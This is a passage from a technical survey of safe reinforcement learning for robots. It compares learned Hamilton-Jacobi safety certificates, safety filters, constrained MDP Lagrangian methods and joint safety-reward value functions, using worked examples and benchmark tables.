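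For the braking car with healthy brakes, the true value is p − v²/8. The function p − v²/4 is a subsolution because it rises at a rate of v under full braking, but it is too cautious. At 6 m/s it requires 9 m of road, when 4.5 m is enough. The function p − v²/10 isn't a subsolution, because even under full braking it falls at a rate of 0.2v. Over a stop from 6 m/s, this adds up to 0.9 m, which is exactly how much the function overstates the true value at that speed.

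Jang and Xiao prove that this holds in general. W can overstate the true value by a given amount only if its violations of the second condition along the machine's path total at least that amount. If someone could prove that the violation never exceeds 0.01 m/s, any state with W of at least 0.01 m would be safe over a one-second horizon.

The network subtracts a non-negative amount from a slightly smoothed margin, so the first condition holds almost by construction. Training enlarges the claimed safe set, penalises violations of the second condition and searches for counterexamples. Only nearby obstacles can matter over one second, so the network takes at most six discs around the car as input, and the search can cover this limited space rather than every possible scene. The search checks 4,096 random arrangements at a time, moves towards the worst violations and adds 64 of them to the training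 data. On two million new arrangements, the second condition failed at 0.08% of points with this search and at 0.22% without it. Using more random training points instead reduced the rate only to 0.16%.

On the three-variable car, the network marked no unsafe state as safe and caused no collisions in the nine settings that fit the six-disc limit. It found at least 96.7% of the true safe set in each. In more crowded scenes, it merged neighbouring discs into larger ones and found as little as 86% of the safe set. In one cluttered scene, it marked 784 unsafe grid points as safe, all outside the range of the training data, where a runtime check would have flagged them.

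No exact solution was available for a quadrotor with ten state variables, so Jang and Xiao used as the reference those states from which at least one of 1,027 input sequences avoided every obstacle. The table gives the share of these reference states that each method marked as safe, then the share of runs that ended in a collision after starting from a state the method had marked as safe.

| Method | Few obstacles | Many obstacles | Large room |
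|---|---|---|---|
| Subsolution network | 99.5% / 0.004% | 79.3% / 0.16% | 96.4% / 0.025% |
| Earlier network for many scenes | 99.8% / 0.05% | 99.0% / 0.60% | 97.8% / 0.18% |
| DeepReach, trained for each scene | 100% / 0.10% | 99.7% / 0.29% | 99.8% / 13.2% |

These are test results, and Jang and Xiao write that "no formal soundness is asserted". The theorem requires the second condition to hold at every claimed state, but training and the search check only some of those states. Their model also has no disturbance. *ConDR* uses subsolutions for the harder problem that includes a worst-case disturbance.

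Exhaustive verification could cover the states that sampling misses. A network built from rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input, consists of many linear pieces. A solver can therefore express a condition on the network as a mixed-integer program and either prove it for a whole region or find a counterexample. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) does this for a critic that rates control inputs as well as states, so the resulting filter needs no model of the dynamics while it runs. Verification is hard to scale to large networks because each unit can double the number of linear pieces.

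*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) shrinks the claimed set before verification to make the proof easier, then retrains the value network on counterexamples. It also learns the dynamics and the safety margin from data. A proof that relies on learned dynamics applies to the real machine only if the dynamics model's error also has a known bound.

### Proving a small set safe and extending it by simulation

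*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* certifies only a small base set and relies on simulation to show that the learned fallback policy can reach it.

The task policy uses this simulation in a new way. Its network ends in a layer that replaces each proposed input with the nearest one that satisfies a set of barrier conditions. To construct these conditions, the layer simulates the fallback policy and computes how a small change to the current state would alter the margin at each later point. An input satisfies the conditions if it does not reduce any of these margins too quickly. The fallback policy's own input always does, so the layer always has at least one input to choose from.

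The theorem guarantees that the machine stays safe forever under any task policy, including an untrained one, if it starts in a state from which the fallback reaches the base set in time without a failure. In the quadrotor test, removing the layer after training reduced the safe rate from 100% to zero. Attaching it only after training kept the rate at 100% but made tracking 41–45% worse. The layer itself therefore provides the safety, and training with it improves performance.

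A three-variable vehicle allowed a comparison with the exact solution. With a longer simulation horizon, the learned fallback could recover from 98.2% of the true safe set in the cross-section examined. For the ten-variable quadrotor, training took about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls to the original ceiling raised the number of conditions from 110 to 312 but increased the decision time by only 32%.

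The proof assumes exact, deterministic dynamics that the layer can differentiate. It also assumes that the conditions hold along the entire simulated path, but the software checks them at a finite number of points, which is enough only if the dynamics are smooth and the points are close together. Computing the derivatives takes time proportional to the cube of the number of state variables, so it would take about 47 times as long for a quadruped with 36 variables as for a system with ten. Foot contacts also make a quadruped's dynamics non-smooth, which violates the proof's assumptions.

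### Strength, size and knowledge of the dynamics

| Method | What it establishes | Disturbances covered | Largest system tested | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Bansal | At most a share ε of sampled states is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β | None | 9 variables | A simulator |
| Huriot and colleagues | A limit on the critic's long-run error rate, measured by its own targets | Any, but without a claim about true safety | Car controlled from camera images | None |
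| Li and colleagues | Every state in a small ball can reach the target safely | All of D | 12 variables | Equations with proven bounds |
| Jang and Xiao | Nothing formal, but very few observed failures | None | 10 variables | Equations |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | Safety forever from every state where the simulated fallback succeeds | None | 10 variables | Exact equations and a certified base set |

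A robust guarantee must cover every disturbance in D. Only the certificates of Li and colleagues do, and they stop applying once the machine reaches its target. The two methods with deterministic proofs need the most knowledge of the dynamics. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), by contrast, assumes nothing about the unknown dynamics. It uses conformal prediction to bound where the machine could be over a finite number of steps, so its guarantee is statistical.

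Sampling is the easiest of these methods to extend to a 36-variable quadruped, and it works better on a value function that is already conservative. Jang and Xiao raised each method's threshold until the method passed Lin and Bansal's test at a failure rate of 0.1%. In the most cluttered car scenes, the six earlier methods kept between 21% and 75% of the true safe set, while the subsolution network kept 90%.

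## Learning the task and the safety constraint together

A safety filter is separate from the task policy and corrects its actions. Most safe reinforcement learning instead trains a single policy to earn reward and avoid failure without a filter. The standard form of this approach limits only the average amount of failure. Newer methods use the safety value while training the task policy, and the best of them now compete with filters.

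### A budget for failures

The commonest formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each step yields a reward and a cost, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the problem is to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ b

where b is a budget that the engineer chooses. If a crash ends the episode, the expected cost is simply the probability of a crash. A budget of 0.01 therefore permits one crash in a hundred episodes, so a delivery robot that makes 1,000 trips a day could crash ten times a day and still satisfy the constraint.

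The best policy may well use the whole budget. Suppose at most 1% of trips may end in a crash. A safe route earns 100 per trip, and a shortcut earns 120 on average but ends in a crash 5% of the time. A policy that takes the shortcut on one trip in five crashes on 1% of trips and earns 104 on average, so always taking the safe route is not optimal.

A low average cost can also be misleading when comparing policies. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained several constrained policies, then checked them with reachability analysis under bounded sensor errors. The policy with the lowest average cost, 1.17, scored lower on both verified safety rates (98.5% and 91.7%) than one with an average cost of 1.52 (99.6% and 94.4%).

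### Why the multiplier reacts late

Most algorithms turn the budget into a price on failure, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The policy maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − b)

and after each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α × (measured cost − b) }

where α is a step size. In the delivery example, the shortcut pays as long as its extra reward of 20 exceeds 0.05λ, that is, until λ reaches 400. Let λ start at 0, let α be 1,000 and let each round consist of 100 trips. A round of shortcuts raises λ by 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 40, so the robot crashes about 50 times in ten rounds before the price is high enough.

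The policy then stops taking the shortcut, and λ falls by 10 per round until the shortcut is worth taking again. From then on, each round of shortcuts is followed by four safe rounds. The crash rate averages the permitted 1% over this cycle, but the final policy crashes on either 5% of trips or none, depending on when training stops.

A budget of zero doesn't solve the problem, because λ still rises only after a crash. If one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, about 90% of the 100-trip rounds contain none, and the algorithm learns nothing about the danger from them. A safety margin can provide information about the danger even in those rounds, because it shrinks before a crash happens.

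Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual update is an integral controller, which reacts to the accumulated violation. They added terms for the current violation and its rate of change, which damp the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances acting on the cost so the update can compensate for them. These refinements have not made the approach reliable on hard problems. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and that a standard Lagrangian method often had poor reward, poor safety or both.

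A single multiplier also has the same value in every state, on an open road as well as next to a wall. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. With the usual update, such a network oscillates even more than a single multiplier. Raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby, and later training can erase it at states that are still dangerous. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the new multiplier at each state explicitly and fit the network to it by regression. They also add a quadratic penalty that acts on a violation immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions.

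### Limiting the worst margin instead of the average cost

Reachability-constrained methods replace the expected cost with the smallest safety margin along the trajectory. If V^π(x) is that margin when the policy π starts from x, the problem becomes

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: V^π(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state in the safe set

Good trips can no longer make up for a crash. No policy can meet the constraint from a starting state outside the safe set, so in those states the policy maximises V^π itself to keep the violation small.

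The Safe Score Matching algorithm of Li and colleagues (2026), for example, trains one critic for reward and one for safety. In states that the safety critic rates as safe, training moves the policy towards inputs with more reward, but only among inputs that the safety critic also rates as safe. In other states, it moves the policy towards inputs with a higher safety value. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an input over several steps. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, such a model can represent both options, while a policy that outputs a single bell curve may average the two and steer into the obstacle.

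On the simulated running robot, the method almost never broke the speed limit and earned a reward of 2,754. A Lagrangian method called CAL earned 2,631 and broke the limit on 28 steps per episode, close to the 25 its training budget allowed. An older reachability-constrained method, RAC, averaged 392 steps over the limit because two of its five training runs broke the limit almost constantly. A strict constraint is therefore not enough if training fails to enforce it. Li and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics with no disturbance and leave the adversarial version to future work.

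*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* combines the two approaches by turning its learned reachability value into a cost and limiting that cost with a multiplier of the kind Stooke and colleagues proposed. The cost can then rise before a skid or collision happens, which removes much of the delay. But the constraint is again on expected cost, so a policy can stay within the budget and still fail in some runs.

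### A task value capped by a safety value

In October 2026, Rao, Jayanth, Eysenbach and Fisac proposed a way to combine reward and safety without a multiplier. Their paper, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, defines two values. The first, Y, is the discounted safety value of the policy that is currently being trained:

Y(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), expected Y at the next state }

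where the current policy and its adversary choose the inputs at the next state. The second is the joint value Q, which the policy maximises:

Q(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(x) } + γ min{ r + Q′, Y(x, u, d) }

Here Q′ is the expected joint value of the next state when the controller picks the best input and the adversary, having seen it, picks the worst disturbance. If Y and g are large, both minimums equal their reward terms, and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, Q = r + γQ′. If Y is small, Q cannot exceed it, however large the future reward. Since rewards are never negative in this setting, an input that leads to failure gets a negative Q and ranks below any safe input.

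The cap makes sense only if safety and reward are on comparable scales, so Rao and colleagues multiply the margin g by a constant K, which multiplies Y as well. Suppose a robot can move at three speeds, with γ = 0.99 and the future values Q′ held fixed for simplicity:

| Speed | r | Q′ | Y for K = 1 | Q for K = 1,000 | Q for K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 80 | −0.05 | −49.5 | −4.9 |
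| Medium | 1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 9.9 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 30 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

The fast option leads to failure, and the policy rejects it at both values of K. With K = 1,000, the policy picks the medium speed, which is the best safe choice. With K = 100, the cap cuts the value of the medium speed to 9.9, so the policy picks the slow one. A low K therefore makes the policy give up reward for safety margin it doesn't need.

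### Why the two values learn at different speeds

The equation for Y is a contraction when the policy is fixed, and the equation for Q is a contraction when Y is fixed. The two together may not be a contraction, because Q determines the policy, the policy determines Y, and Y caps Q. For example, if two inputs have joint values of 10.00 and 10.01, a tiny update can reverse their order. The policy then switches from one input to the other, and Y can jump from safe to unsafe.

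The algorithm therefore updates Y much faster than Q. After each small change in Q, Y can settle near the new policy's true safety value before it affects Q again. The same technique keeps the adversary close to its best response in ISAACS and MAGICS, but here it is applied to two critics.

### What is proved for finite tables

The theorems cover problems with finitely many states, inputs and disturbances, where a table stores every value. They concern tables of Q whose best inputs keep the system in the safe set whatever the disturbance. Rao and colleagues prove that once the idealised learning process has reached such a table, it never leaves this group of tables, and that it is drawn in from any table close enough to the group. They also prove that the process then converges to the highest return any safe policy can achieve, provided that K is at least

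K* = (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ)

where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value, for K = 1, that these policies have anywhere in the safe set. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, K* is 1,010. With δ = 0.01, it is 10,100. At this scale, the cap is always above the largest possible return of a safe policy and never interferes with it. If δ is zero, no finite K is guaranteed to be enough, though under a further condition the loss of return shrinks to nothing as K grows.

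The convergence theorem assumes that learning ends up near the safe tables, so it doesn't show that training from an arbitrary start gets there. It also assumes that Y is clearly negative for every input that can take the system out of the safe set. Discounting can break this second assumption, because at γ = 0.99 a distant but unavoidable failure can still have a positive value. The theorems also don't guarantee safety during training, because they only describe the policy that a given table produces, and early tables may produce unsafe policies.

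Rao and colleagues checked the theory on a cart that must stay within 1 m of the centre of a track but earns the most reward at 1.2 m. With 60,379 states and no disturbance, they could compute everything exactly. No method left the permitted range, but they differed in how much return they lost compared with the best safe policy:

| Method | Average return lost |
|---|---|
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |
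| Ordinary task value, restricted to safe inputs at runtime | 0.30 |
| Ordinary task policy with a switching filter | 0.45 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 |

The joint value matched the best safe policy only at the largest K. At half that K, it did slightly worse than an ordinary switching filter.

### JointSAC

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks. Their algorithm, JointSAC, builds on ISAACS but has two critics, one for Y and one for Q. The joint critic's learning rate is half the safety critic's, although the theory requires this ratio to shrink towards zero.

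They tested it in 11 simulated environments where an adversary pushed the robot. In three, the robot only had to stay upright, and in the other eight it also had to obey a speed limit. They trained each method five times per environment and tested each run for 300 episodes. The table gives average reward and average cost for five of the environments. Each step that violates a constraint adds 1 to the cost. One of the two Lagrangian methods builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the other on soft actor-critic (SAC). "v0" and "v1" are two versions of the same task.

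| Environment | JointSAC | Switching filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0 | 674 / 0.05 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v1) | 2,238 / 0 | 1,152 / 0 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |

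JointSAC earned more reward than the switching filter in 10 of the 11 environments, and the two were practically tied in the last, a simple pendulum. On Hopper, JointSAC earned nearly three times as much. In the other four rows, at least one Lagrangian method earned more than JointSAC, but always at a higher cost. Whether the extra reward is worth it depends on how serious a violation is. A cost of 0.15 may be acceptable if the robot briefly runs too fast, but not if it falls on a person.

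If each fall ends the episode and counts once, the cost of 0.03 on Hopper amounts to about 45 falls in 1,500 episodes, while the filter had none. The spread across the five training runs, 0.08, is about as large as it can be with this average, so almost all the falls probably came from one run, whose controller would have fallen in roughly 15% of its episodes.

Rao and colleagues had to tune K for each robot, from 200 for the pendulum to 1,200 for most of the larger ones. They chose the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training, so the near-zero costs partly reflect this choice. Raising K generally increased reward, but very high values made training unstable on Walker2d. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose approximation errors end up "violating strict forward invariance", the property that a safe policy stays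 safe as learning continues.

### Training the task policy under a fixed filter

The switching filter in these tests corrected a task policy trained without regard to safety. An alternative is to train the filter first and then train the task policy with the filter in place.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026) proves that learning with a safety filter does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter always outputs a safe input and never changes an input that is already safe. The learner treats the filter as part of the environment. It proposes an input, which the filter may replace, and receives only the resulting reward and next state.

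The highest return with the filter equals the highest return of any safe policy. The machine carries out a safe policy whatever the learner proposes, so the learner can't do better than the best safe policy. It can do as well, because the best safe policy proposes only safe inputs, which the filter leaves unchanged. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, and the machine stays safe throughout training if every episode starts in the safe set. In the delivery example, the learner would end up with the safe route and its reward of 100. It couldn't get the 104 allowed by the budget, because that requires crashes.

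This result changes how to interpret the cart experiment. Rao and colleagues computed the best safe policy by allowing only safe inputs while learning the task values, which gives the same return as training under a perfect filter. At its best, the joint value only matched that return.

With a learned filter, the theorem no longer applies. A filter that is too cautious blocks some good policies. One that lets some unsafe inputs through may be worse in training than in testing, because a learner trained to maximize reward can discover those inputs and come to rely on them. In experiments with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a filter that simulated the fallback policy prevented all violations during training, in all five runs on both tasks. With a filter based on the learned value, the car still had some violations, though fewer than with ordinary soft actor-critic or Constrained Policy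 Optimization (CPO), a standard CMDP method. Both filtered versions ended with at least as much reward as either baseline. On a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle close to a wall, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time on crashes.

### Robot contests

*Turning Safety into Competence*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, tests the same method in games between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. Wu and colleagues trained the task policies with the MAGICS filter in place, partly against earlier versions of those policies. Their robots won 76.5% of games in the first version and 77.5% in the second.

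To test whether the filter alone explained this, they added it to four other methods after training. The table gives the share of games won, then the share without a safety violation.

| Method | Race, no filter | Race, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% / 84.2% | 51.3% / 87.6% | 68.1% / 69.7% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
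| Penalty in the reward | 52.8% / 75.9% | 53.5% / 89.2% | 51.4% / 68.9% | 41.6% / 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% / 65.3% | 40.5% / 84.3% | 22.3% / 46.9% | 30.6% / 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% / 69.1% | 44.6% / 91.5% | 63.0% / 67.6% | 49.5% / 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer but rarely made them win much more often. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four methods won clearly less often with it. A policy trained without the filter loses time and position whenever the filter overrides it, while training with the filter teaches a policy to avoid being overridden. This supports training with the filter in place. It also suggests that JointSAC's large lead over methods given a filter afterwards is weak evidence of how it would compare with a policy trained with one. None of these papers makes that comparison.

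Wu and colleagues also prove that with perfect filters, neither player at an equilibrium of the filtered game can be exploited by an opponent that also plays safely. In the race, the win rate of the strongest opponent among the nine methods exceeded its loss rate by only 11 percentage points against their policy, compared with 54 to 75 points against the others. But all nine opponents already existed, and one trained specifically to beat this policy might do much better.

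Against a human, their real robot had ten trials as attacker and ten as defender, and it completed its task seven times in each role. The best alternative, trained with episodes that ended at a violation, succeeded five times as attacker and six times as defender. With so few trials, this difference is only weak evidence that their method is better. The robot trained with CPO had no violations as defender, but it kept away from the human and never stopped the attack.
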